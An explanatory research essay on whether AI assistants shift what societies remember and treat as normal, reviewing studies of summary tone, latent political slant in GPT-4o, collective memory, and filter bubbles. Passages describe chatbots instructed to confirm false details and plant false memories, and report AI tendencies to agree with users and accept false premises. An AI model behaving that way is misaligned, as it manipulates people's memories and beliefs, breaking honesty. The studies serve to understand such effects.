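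The direction of changes has been easier to measure for tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model, GPT-4o mini, classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's classification differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

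The detailed figures for the news interviews show that most of the changes cancel each other out, so the slant is smaller than it sounds. The last three columns of the table below combine the separate shifts that Alessa and colleagues report.

| Model | Tone changed | Became negative | Stopped being negative | Net change in negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 8.7% | 11.3% | −2.6 points |
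| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 8.0% | 9.0% | −1.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 7.8% | 10.0% | −2.2 points |
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 7.4% | 13.8% | −6.4 points |

On balance, all four models made the news slightly less negative, but by much less than the headline rate suggests. That rate also counts GPT-4o mini's classification mistakes as changes, which inflates it further. Phi-3-mini did have a strong lean on the Amazon reviews, where it turned 21.2% of the texts from positive to neutral and only 1.6% from neutral to positive.

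These are small or old models, and current assistants may not lean the same way. Alessa and colleagues also assume that a change of tone affects readers. They cite earlier research suggesting that how a product is framed influences whether people buy it, which gives this assumption some support for reviews but little for news.

Outdated facts are a more obvious possible source of a consistent slant, because they always err towards the past. The EBU and BBC call outdated information one of the most common accuracy problems. Besides the error about the late Pope, ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor after he had left office, and Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way based on a BBC article from 2006.

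An outdated answer hides change by making the present look like the past, the reverse of what happened to Pauly's fisheries scientists. However, it has a limited effect on long-run comparisons. If a fish stock falls by 2 points a year and an assistant's information is always two years old, the assistant overstates the present level by 4 points. That error is the same after 40 years as after 10, so outdated answers would hide a recent collapse much better than a long decline.

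Omissions could do more harm because a fact-check can miss them, as with the cod. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, warns that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context. In one of the EBU's examples, ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or 11%. But researchers had been able to investigate only 29 of the 219, so the relevant share was 25 of 29, or 86%.

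Summaries may also drop history because of where it appears in the text. Alessa and colleagues found that summaries matched the beginning of a text more closely than the middle or the end. The difference was small on average and exceeded their threshold in only 4–6% of the news interviews. News articles often start with the latest development and leave the background for later, so summaries could lose the older figures first. None of the researchers tested this, and the news texts Alessa and colleagues used were interviews, which don't follow this order.

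"Is climate change getting better?" was the EBU question that came closest to asking about a baseline. Excluding sourcing issues, 38% of the responses to it had a significant issue. The examples point in opposite directions. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected that ChatGPT wrote of "positive developments", while the German broadcaster ARD objected that Gemini called for drastic cuts in emissions as if this were ARD's own view. The rate and a few examples don't show whether the answers as a whole made climate change look smaller or larger than it was.

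## How do media shape what a society remembers?

An error or omission in an AI answer can shift a baseline only if people come to remember the past that way. What they remember depends heavily on the people around them, as the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs argued in the 1920s when he introduced the term "collective memory". *Communicative and Cultural Memory* (Assmann, 2008) credits him with showing this and adds that memories last about as long as the social bonds behind them. A fisherman who moves inland and never talks about fish again will probably forget details that his old crewmates remember.

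The historian Marc Bloch objected that Halbwachs had applied the psychology of individuals to groups. In her introduction to Erll and Nünning's handbook *Cultural Memory Studies* (2008), Astrid Erll accepts that a nation's "memory" is a metaphor, since remembering happens in individual brains. But she argues that no memory is purely individual, because people recall the past using patterns they get from their companions and their media.

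The claim that AI shifts what a society remembers could mean that AI changes most people's beliefs about the past, or that it changes the books, monuments and websites that represent the past in public. Either change can happen without the other.

### Living memory and institutional memory

Jan Assmann divides collective memory into two kinds. Communicative memory, or living memory, is what people tell each other in everyday conversation. It has no specialists or institutions, and it reaches back about 80 to 100 years, the span of three or four generations alive together. Cultural memory is what a society keeps in texts, images, rituals and monuments, which priests, teachers, scholars and other specialists look after. It can reach back thousands of years.

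The anthropologist Jan Vansina found that oral societies in Africa knew a lot about recent times and the origin of the world, but very little about the period in between. He called this period the "floating gap", and it moves forward in time as generations die. Assmann sees the same pattern in societies with writing, where people rely on dates from schoolbooks for events beyond living memory.

Halbwachs had also noticed this movement. In a passage that Hoskins quotes, he wrote that a group's memory never extends past a certain boundary, which shifts as the group enters a new phase. Pauly later described something similar in fisheries science, though a fisheries career is much shorter than 80 years.

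Assmann argues that knowledge about the past becomes cultural memory only when a group treats it as part of who it is. Baselines are unlikely to meet this condition. A fishing town, for example, is more likely to commemorate its drowned crews than its average catch. People mostly pass on what was ordinary by talking about it, so the memory tends to disappear when the last witnesses die.

### Forgotten but still in the archive

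Aleida Assmann's *Canon and Archive* (2010) distinguishes the canon, the part of the past that a society actively uses, from the archive, the part that it only stores. People teach, exhibit and perform the canon. Material in the archive, such as a box of logbooks recording ordinary fishing catches, can survive but may go unread for a century.

Purely oral cultures have no archive, so a song is lost once people stop performing it. A society with writing can forget something and still have a record of it. The Beverly logbooks sat in Waltham while fisheries scientists treated much smaller stocks as normal. This forgetting did not require anyone to destroy or falsify records.

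This kind of forgetting can be reversed if someone keeps the records and someone later reads them. Many organisations keep records only while they need them. *Das Archiv als Labor des Neuen*, an essay published by the Wiener Festwochen, a Vienna arts festival, calls such collections functional archives and gives the example of a doctor's surgery, which disposes of the files of dead patients. A historian could have used those files to study how ill people normally were in 1975.

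AI assistants can draw on both the canon and the archive. A language model that answers without retrieving documents probably draws more on the canon, since training favours what many pages repeat. Merrill, Smit and Smits prompted ChatGPT about historical activists and concluded that dominant forms of memory influence the training data of such chatbots. Retrieval could help a model draw more on the archive, at least where the documents are online.

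### How a retelling can make listeners forget

Leaving something out of a story can do more than fail to inform people. It can make them forget what they already knew. Cuc, Koppel and Hirst (2007), in *Silence Is Not Golden*, demonstrated this with pairs of people. Their procedure works as follows, with fish as an illustration:

1. A speaker and a listener study the same material, say several facts about cod and several about herring.
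2. The speaker recalls some of the cod facts aloud while the listener listens.
3. Later, both try to recall everything they studied.

Nobody mentioned the herring facts in the second step, so listeners' memory of them shows how much people forget anyway. If listeners remember the unmentioned cod facts even less well, hearing the other cod facts must have weakened their memory of the unmentioned ones.

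When a speaker recalls some facts and leaves out related ones, both speaker and listener can become more likely to forget what was left out. Cuc and colleagues found this effect in listeners, and psychologists call it socially shared retrieval-induced forgetting. It appeared when people had learned pairs of items, when they had learned stories, and when two people had a conversation. The usual explanation is that listeners search their own memory along with the speaker and suppress related facts that compete with the one they are looking for.

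Later experiments tested real memories. Coman, Manier and Hirst (2009) found the same effect in people's memories of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were emotional and well rehearsed. They suggest that the effect helps to form collective memories, because people who talk to each other come to forget the same things. In *Forgetting Our Personal Past*, Stone, Barnier and colleagues (2012) studied memories from people's own lives, arguing that the effect must be shown with meaningful material before it can be taken seriously.

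If an AI summary compares today's cod stocks with those of the 1980s and leaves out the 1852 figure, a reader who once knew that figure would become less likely to recall it. This is an inference, because people in these experiments were listening to other people. If it holds, one popular summary could make a great many readers less likely to recall the same fact, whereas separate conversations leave out different things. Television news has been able to do this for decades, though.

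People also can't forget a figure they never knew, so the mechanism doesn't explain why a young person takes the 1980s as normal. It would mainly affect older people and specialists, who matter to the baseline argument because they could otherwise contradict a slanted account.

Selective recall may not always harm memory, either. There was already evidence that it can improve an individual's memory of the remaining material when *Selective memory retrieval in social groups* (Abel and Baeuml, 2015) studied how access to the setting in which people first learned something affects the outcome in groups. Someone recalling the fish of their childhood learned about them long ago and somewhere else, so the laboratory result may not apply to them.

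### What do memory scholars think is new?

People have worried since ancient times about how new media affect memory. According to Jan Assmann, Indian Brahmins and Celtic Druids distrusted writing as a way of handing down sacred knowledge. They usually said that copying would introduce errors, but he suspects they really feared that outsiders would read the texts. Print and computers later gave people less reason to memorise anything. Aleida Assmann asks in *Cultural Memory and Western Civilization* why anyone should learn by heart what a book or computer supplies so easily.

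A new medium can also leave collective memory unchanged. In Minoan and Mycenaean Greece, people used the scripts Linear A and Linear B for economic records, and the scripts disappeared along with the palaces that used them. But in Egypt, Mesopotamia and China, writing spread from such specialised uses into other parts of the culture. Jan Assmann sees the turning point as when people use writing for cultural memory itself. By that standard, asking an AI assistant what life was like in 1950 matters much more for collective memory than asking it to write code.

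People have always invented pasts, though Hoskins sees the invented past that generative AI can produce as a real break with earlier media. In 1941 Halbwachs described how memorials turned Palestine into a site of Christian memory after the Roman Empire adopted Christianity, and how church doctrine and power shaped the result. Historical novels and films also leave people with scenes that never took place.

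More unusually, AI can invent a past when nobody intends it to. At an exhibition in Vienna, Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer (2025) set up a game in which visitors travelled back to 1936 to investigate the murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick. Five models narrated the game: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3.1. In most cases they correctly named the murderer, a former student, Johann Nelböck. But they sometimes added people who had never existed or who, like the physicist Ernst Mach, were already dead by 1936.

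Nelböck's motive is more relevant to baselines, because it affects how normal political violence seems to have been in 1930s Vienna. In one game, ChatGPT stressed right-wing ideology. When the researchers asked Grok 3, a model from xAI, to check the game's historical accuracy, it described his motives as "personal and psychological, not directly political". These models are now old, and a game invites more invention than a factual question does. The study did not examine whether the game changed what players remembered.

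Hoskins's other main claim is that AI lets people converse with the past. One of his examples is from early 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. The Japanese broadcaster NHK recorded Yoshiko Kajimoto, who survived the atomic bombing of Hiroshima at 14, answering 900 questions. Visitors choose from 99 questions, and a life-size image of her gives the recorded answer. A generative version could answer any question, but it could also say things she never said.

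People talked about the past long before print, so AI mostly revives an old form on a far larger scale. Grandparents, unlike books and television programmes, can answer follow-up questions. Jan Assmann distinguishes the informal talk of living memory from material that dates from long before anyone alive was born, but AI assistants combine the two. Good history teachers do this too, though few adults have access to one. Accurate answers could carry ordinary facts about 1852 across the floating gap, but people may find errors harder to doubt in a friendly conversation than in a textbook.

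According to its synopsis, Hoskins's book *Memorybot* (2026) applies the argument to AI versions of the dead, including a murdered teenager whom someone interviews as though he were alive. Such cases are weak evidence of how a whole population remembers. In a 2021 interview with Hoskins, the psychologist Daniel Schacter said there was no evidence that frequent use of social media had altered memory in general, though he didn't rule out that it might in the future. Hoskins replies that generative AI has since changed the situation, but he supports this with examples rather than measurements.

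### Chatbots as participants

Makhortykh (2024) argues in *Shall the robots remember* that people should count AI systems as participants in communication about the past. He distinguishes exchanges between humans, between humans and machines, and between machines, as when a chatbot requests results from a search engine. Merrill and colleagues similarly call chatbots "a new kind of mnemonic actor" and argue that humans and chatbots prompt each other to remember.

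Media influenced which parts of the past people see long before chatbots. Makhortykh describes search engines as gatekeepers, and newspaper editors had that role much earlier. An old photograph can also prompt someone to remember, but a chatbot's answer, unlike a photograph, can change with the user's assumptions because it depends on how they phrase the question.

Makhortykh also points out that chatbots generate new text and can give different people different accounts of the past, while mass media and institutions kept their message about it fairly constant. He cites research in which chatbots represented historical events differently depending on the language of the question. But he adds that limited training data and a narrow group of testers could make chatbots' accounts more alike in the long run. So it is unclear whether AI leads to many baselines or to one.

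A historian can look up what a newspaper printed about cod in 1985 and know that the same text went to all its readers. No equivalent public record exists of the answers an AI assistant gave in 2026, because users received separate answers in private. This makes any influence on memory harder to reconstruct later. Search engines had already personalised their results, but they sent people to pages that others could read as well, so assistants seem to differ in kind from search engines as well as from print and television.

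### Could AI hold baselines back?

Öhman (2025) argues in *Wherever there is AI there is memory* that Hoskins, Makhortykh and Merrill overstate the divide between humans and machines, even where they try to overcome it. He sees the main conflict as one between the past and the present. He describes data as traces of past events, which training refines much as a refinery turns the remains of dead organisms into fuel. Any use of a model, even to find a tumour in an X-ray, therefore extends the human past into the present.

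Öhman's main example is the law. He borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of judges to authors who write successive chapters of one novel. Each has to respect the earlier chapters but decides what they mean for the story now. If judges let AI interpret the law, both the earlier chapters and their interpretation come from the past. Öhman objects to this "tyranny of the past" even when the AI is unbiased and more accurate than a judge.

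If he is right, AI would keep old baselines in use, as when Llama 3.1 applied outdated standards to lead in workers' blood. That might be welcome for fish stocks, since Pauly complained that scientists gave up old standards of comparison too easily. But books and statutes also let the dead influence the living. AI differs mainly in applying old material to new questions without a person interpreting it each time.

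The argument also doesn't specify which part of the past would constrain people. A model trained mostly on recent text would hold them to the recent past, and present-day developers decide how to tune it. Öhman leaves open whether AI-written training text counts as a trace of the past.

Retraining weakens the effect further. Suppose a fish stock falls by 1 point a year, and a model's baseline for normal is the average of the last 30 years, which is about 15 points above the present level. If its developers retrain it every year on the latest 30 years, the baseline will still be only about 15 points above the present level after a century, though the stock will have fallen by 100 points. A model that was never retrained would keep its original baseline, which would show the whole later decline, but most users would have switched to a newer model long before then.

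## Do AI accounts of the past change memory and opinion?

Researchers can test part of the argument by giving people an AI account of a past event and then questioning them. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, did this with 1,912 Americans, using accounts of two little-known events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 people stopped work. The other was the campaign of the Third World Liberation Front, a group of student organisations whose protests in 1968 led to the creation of ethnic studies departments.

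Each participant read about both events in one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three, which were a default version, a liberal one and a conservative one. To slant the summaries, the researchers first gave the model typically liberal or conservative answers to survey questions. All the summaries were factually accurate. After reading each summary, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

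| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means that a random reader of the default summaries is more liberal than a random Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups did not differ. For the liberal version, the figure is about 58%.

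The default version matters most for the baseline argument because its slant appeared without anyone asking for it. Shu and colleagues call this latent bias. They also found that GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, so the slant probably wasn't limited to the two texts.

The default version's effect on readers is less certain. With about 478 people per group, a rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere between 0.01 and 0.19 points. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default version had no significant effect on any group. The liberal version moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, moving them by 0.17 points.

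The default version showed an effect across all readers but not within any group of them, perhaps partly because a small effect is harder to detect in a smaller group. However, a further statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within each group. If that is right, the overall difference could be due to chance, for instance because slightly more liberals happened to get the default version. The evidence that a deliberate slant can move opinion is therefore stronger than the evidence that GPT-4o's default slant does.

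The study also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether the difference in opinions arose because GPT-4o moved its readers to the left or because Wikipedia moved its readers to the right.

Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the team would probably have found no effect for well-known events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, because many people already have firm views on them. This limits the finding a lot for political history, but less for baselines such as how much cod there was in 1852, because hardly anyone has firm views on those.

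### How can readers learn more and still be swayed?

The same team found in *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) that people remembered more facts from AI summaries than from human-written ones, as measured by how many factual questions they answered correctly. The first experiment had 193 participants and compared a ChatGPT text on the Seattle strike with a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. The second covered both events and used Wikipedia for the human-written text. Its participants were probably the same people as in the opinion study, since the events, the four versions and the reported sample of 1,912 all match. If so, the opinion results date from spring 2024, and newer models may have a different slant.

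The effect was the same size in both experiments (d = 0.48), so a randomly chosen reader of the AI text would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the human text about 63% of the time. In the first experiment, the researchers gave ChatGPT the quiz questions and answers and told it to cover them, which gave it an advantage. The second was fairer because every version contained the answers. The AI texts tended to have shorter sentences and scored as more readable, which may explain the result. Readers of the AI texts still scored higher when they were told that AI had written them, and when the texts had a political slant.

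Readers could recall facts better and still shift their opinions because the quiz covered only facts that all the versions shared. The versions could differ in tone, emphasis and what else they included. One account of the strike might give the figure of 65,000 workers and then explain why they struck, while another might give the same figure and then describe the disruption to the city. Both groups of readers would get the number right but might form different views of strikes. A clear text could increase both recall and the shift in opinion if people absorb its framing along with its facts, though neither study tested this.

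The recall result suggests that if an assistant includes a baseline such as the 1852 cod estimate, people may remember it better than if they had read it in an encyclopedia. But the quiz couldn't show what readers missed when the AI summary left something out. The researchers also tested recall right after reading, so the advantage might be gone a week later.

### Can AI plant a false memory?

Three experiments from the MIT Media Lab tested whether AI can make people remember things that never happened. One of the researchers was the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, whose earlier work showed that the wording of a question can change what witnesses remember.

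Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups of 50. Three groups then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. For example, one question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. One group answered in a written survey, one talked to a chatbot that followed a script, and one talked to a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The control group skipped these questions.

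The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to confirm the false details. If a participant accepted the false detail about the car, the chatbot praised the answer and elaborated on it. One participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, and the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records. The participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

The table shows the share of the five false details that people said they remembered.

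| Group | Same session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Chan and colleagues stress that the GPT-4 group had as many false memories after a week as at the start. But over that week, false memories nearly doubled in the control group, which never used the chatbot. The chatbot's measured effect, which is the gap between the two groups, therefore shrank by more than a third, from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points.

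The GPT-4 group also had higher average confidence in its false memories than the control group, even after a week, but part of this difference only reflects how many false memories each group had. A false memory counted for at least 1 on the confidence scale, yet the control group averaged 0.48 in the first session, so the averages must include zeros for people without false memories.

In the second experiment, *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) showed 200 people 24 images for two minutes, had them play Pac-Man for another two, and then showed them a second set. The control group saw the same images again. One group saw the images after AI had edited half of them, another saw AI-generated videos of the original images, and a third saw AI-generated videos of the edited ones. Later in the same session, all the groups answered questions about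 the original images.

On the 12 images that could be edited, the control group gave 2.3 wrong answers on average. People who saw videos of unedited images gave 2.8, those who saw edited images gave 3.8, and those who saw videos of edited images gave 4.6. Participants knew they were looking at "enhanced" images, but not what had changed.

This experiment is the closest to a shifting baseline because one of its edits removed melting ice from a landscape. Edits to the environment, the category that included the ice, produced the largest relative increase in false memories, 2.2 times the control group's rate. But people who misremember a photograph they saw a few minutes ago haven't necessarily changed their idea of how much ice there used to be.

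In the third experiment, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people in five groups read an article, and some then got misleading information about it from an AI summary or a chatbot. The chatbot led to significantly more false memories than the summary. The summary's own effect is less clear, because the paper's abstract says it increased false memories, while PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports no reliable difference from the control group. PsyPost also notes that the researchers tested only immediate recall and that the article had no particular personal relevance for the participants.

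In all three experiments, the researchers set up the AI material to mislead. The results show what is possible, but not how often people form false memories when they use an ordinary assistant. They also don't show that AI is better than people at creating false memories. The robbery experiment had no group in which a human interviewer confirmed the same false details. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which a social robot that gave people wrong information influenced their memory about as much as a human did.

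Some features of the experiments do resemble everyday use. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems tend to agree with their users, so an ordinary assistant might confirm a mistaken memory without being instructed to. Suzgun and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 tends to accept false premises suggests the same. Phones now offer AI tools that remove people or objects from photographs. Someone who looks through the edited pictures in 2045 could misremember a place they knew well, even though nobody meant to deceive them.

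### Do readers notice a slant?

Readers can allow for a slant if they notice it. *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrote news articles in neutral or highly emotional language, with either several perspectives or only one. In the test, 180 people each read one of the four versions of an article about FEMA, the American disaster agency, and another 45 read the original.

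Readers rated the original and the neutral version with only one perspective almost the same. On a seven-point scale, the original got 5.0 for bias and 5.38 for trustworthiness, and the one-sided version got 5.02 and 5.20, so readers hardly seemed to notice that the other side was missing. They did respond to emotional language. On a five-point scale, average disgust rose from 2.62 for the original to 3.36 for both emotional versions.

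These results deserve some caution because the study was designed to detect medium-sized effects and would probably have missed one as small as the default slant's (d = 0.14). The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and many of them may not have paid attention. Khatiwada and colleagues discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written answers, some because they were copied or clearly written by AI, but kept the same people's ratings. Careless ratings would make the versions look more alike than they were.

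The paper's abstract and results section also contradict each other on whether telling readers about the AI improved their trust. The abstract reports a modest improvement, but the results section reports a fall of about 0.26 points. Readers saw the original article at the same stage, so the fall could also have come from comparing the two texts.

People who know that something came from AI may soon forget that it did. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people worked on ideas with and without AI, and a week later they misremembered which was which. These were people's own ideas rather than facts about the past. But if the same happens with facts, someone who distrusts chatbots could still repeat a chatbot's claim about the 1980s after forgetting where it came from.

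### Do small effects add up?

A shift of 0.1 points among readers would change a whole society's average opinion much less, because most people don't read the summary. The Reuters Institute's surveys suggest that 10% to 34% of people ask AI about the past in a given week. If that share of a population read the default summaries instead of Wikipedia, average opinion would move by 0.01 to 0.03 points. Readers may pass on what they learned, which would spread the effect further.

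Karell told Dolan that the effects might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but that finding out will take further research. The total effect would depend heavily on how much of the shift in opinion fades between uses. Suppose each summary moves a reader's opinion by s points, and a fraction f of the accumulated shift fades before the next one. After many summaries, the shift levels off at s/f. With s = 0.1, that is 0.11 points if 90% fades each time, 0.2 points if half fades, and a full point if only 10% fades.

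None of these studies measured f for opinions, because Shu and colleagues asked participants for theirs right after each summary. The robbery experiment included a delay of only a week, and it tested false memories. There is some evidence that AI can change beliefs for longer. Shu and colleagues cite Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who reported in 2024 that dialogues with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But a dialogue that responds to one person's views is likely to have a stronger effect than a summary that someone skims.

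The formula also assumes that every summary pushes in the same direction. If people use several sources with different slants, the effects will partly cancel. If they choose sources that match their politics, the average could stay the same while the two sides move apart. Shu and colleagues found that liberals who read the liberal version moved 0.2 points to the left and conservatives who read the conservative version moved 0.17 points to the right. Together, these shifts would widen the gap between them by almost 0.4 points, about four times the overall effect of the default version.

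None of these experiments measured what people believe was normal in the past. Shu and colleagues asked participants whether strikes are appropriate, but not how common strikes were in 1919 or how hard life was for the workers. Someone may become more sympathetic to strikers without changing their picture of 1919.

Even if readers' picture of the past changes, it may not change in the direction the baseline argument requires. A sympathetic account of the strike might emphasize how badly employers treated workers, and readers could conclude that conditions have improved more since 1919 than they had thought. A liberal slant would then make the long-run change look larger, which is the opposite of what a shifting baseline does.

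## What became of the filter bubble prediction?

In the experiments on AI summaries, researchers decided who read which account of the past. Outside the laboratory, an assistant could tailor its account to each user, and different people could then learn different histories. People had the same worry about search engines and social media fifteen years ago, and researchers have tested it many times since.

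Eli Pariser named the worry in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, describes how websites use what a person and similar people have liked to guess what that person will want next. Pariser writes that these guesses together create "a unique universe of information for each of us". He accepted that people had always picked media to suit themselves, but he thought the filter bubble differed in three ways. Each person would be alone in it, whereas viewers of a golf channel share it with other viewers. People would not see the filter, whereas someone who turns on Fox News knows roughly what slant to expect. They would also never have chosen it. *Eli Pariser on the Filter Bubble*, from Democracy Now!, gives the standard example of a 2011 search for "Egypt", which showed some people news of the revolution and others only holiday information.

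The prediction combines three claims: the same search gives different people different results, each person therefore sees a narrower range of material, and this affects what they believe. According to a description of Pariser's *The Filter Bubble*, people would mainly get news that is "pleasant and familiar" and confirms what they already think. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, people searching for pizza in Boston and New York should get different restaurants, but this won't distort their view of the world.

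### How different were the search results?

Personalisation can't be measured just by comparing two people's search results, because the results can differ for other reasons. Two people who search at the same moment can get different pages because Google is updating its index, their requests reach different data centres, or the company is running a test. An earlier search can also affect the next one. When researchers in Boston searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters, Google added the shop's branches in Hawaii to the results.

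*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, controlled for this noise. The researchers had 200 people run a list of searches on Google and 100 people do the same on Bing. On average, personalisation changed 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's. For Google, that is about one link on a page of ten, and changes were more common near the bottom of the page. Searches about politics, news and local businesses varied the most.

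They then created accounts that differed in only one respect, such as browsing history or links clicked, and ran 120 searches from each. Only being logged in and the computer's location made a measurable difference. Past searches and clicks had no detectable effect, although Pariser expected the filters to use them.

Other methods have produced larger estimates of personalisation. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) describes an earlier comparison in which only 53% of results appeared in both personalised and unpersonalised academic searches. That comparison used Startpage and Tor, which hide who is searching. Tor can also make a search appear to come from another country, so some of the difference may come from location. Hannák and colleagues' figure is more convincing because they used controls, though they call it a lower bound and warn that search companies keep changing their systems.

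### What people saw and what they chose

A search engine could still narrow people's reading without knowing much about them. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of a paper published in *Nature* in 2023, used data from several hundred Americans who installed a browser extension around the elections of 2018 and 2020. The extension saved the results Google showed them, and the researchers also collected data on the links they followed and the sites they visited, whether through Google or not.

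Each news site had a score from −1 (only Democrats shared its links on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did). The table shows the gap in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in what Google showed people was about as big as the one between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The gap in what they visited matched the one between Fox News and Breitbart, which is further to the right. So most of the sorting happened when people chose what to read, and they chose more partisan news than Google showed them. Some of the small gap in what Google showed also came from how people worded their searches.

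The scores describe whole sites, so they can't show whether two people read different articles from the same newspaper. Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that people who reached a news site through Google were more politically mixed than its other visitors.

Facebook fits the prediction better. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) used data on all active adult users in the United States. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources.

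It is less clear how much of this the ranking algorithm causes, because users choose their own friends and pages. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, summarises a study of political news on Facebook. Liberal and conservative audiences were more separate in what they saw than in what they could have seen, and more separate still in what they clicked on. A letter in *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), replies that the ranking did not increase this separation overall. Iyer also describes an experiment that replaced the ranking with a chronological feed. The share of like-minded material fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, but the share from the other side also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%. The algorithm had been showing people a larger share of both, which further complicates Pariser's account.

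### What happened when researchers changed the feed?

That experiment was one of several that academics ran with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users the chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. But the feed did not significantly change their political knowledge, views on issues or affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one).

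Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter bubble directly by cutting the share of like-minded content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from about 54% to 36%, again for three months. They detected no change in any of eight measures of attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They would therefore probably have detected an effect as large as that of GPT-4o's default history summaries (0.14).

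The change was smaller than it sounds, because news made up only 6.7% of what the median user saw. If the cut applied evenly, it replaced about one like-minded news item in every hundred posts. Iyer lists other possible reasons for the result, including that a tense presidential election is a hard time to change anyone's mind.

Knowledge was a little easier to change than attitudes. In another of the experiments, removing reshared posts reduced political knowledge, according to a comment by Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, in Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). Iyer adds that participants knew less of the news, but their knowledge of the election did not change detectably. So people could lose track of how things used to be while their feelings about the two parties stayed the same.

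### The dispute over the emergency changes

Meta was changing the algorithm while these experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, some of them to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with this altered algorithm but did not mention the measures.

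Bagchi and colleagues found in a separate Meta dataset that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after 3 November 2020. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, that difference would have been about 22% without them. The drop covers only the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, so the true figure is probably between 22% and 41%.

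Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes twelve of the measures from a leaked congressional memo that he helped write. On 30 November, Meta lifted the measure aimed at voter-fraud keywords, and it lifted several others in December. The public doesn't know when most of the others applied.

Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their results and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper noted that a different ranking system might have given different results. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, mocks this caveat because any experiment might have turned out differently if it had been a different experiment. Accounts also differ on whether the academics knew about the measures. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced changes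 publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. It weakens the findings on attitudes less, and those of Nyhan and colleagues least, because both of their groups had algorithmic feeds and the emergency measures presumably affected both.

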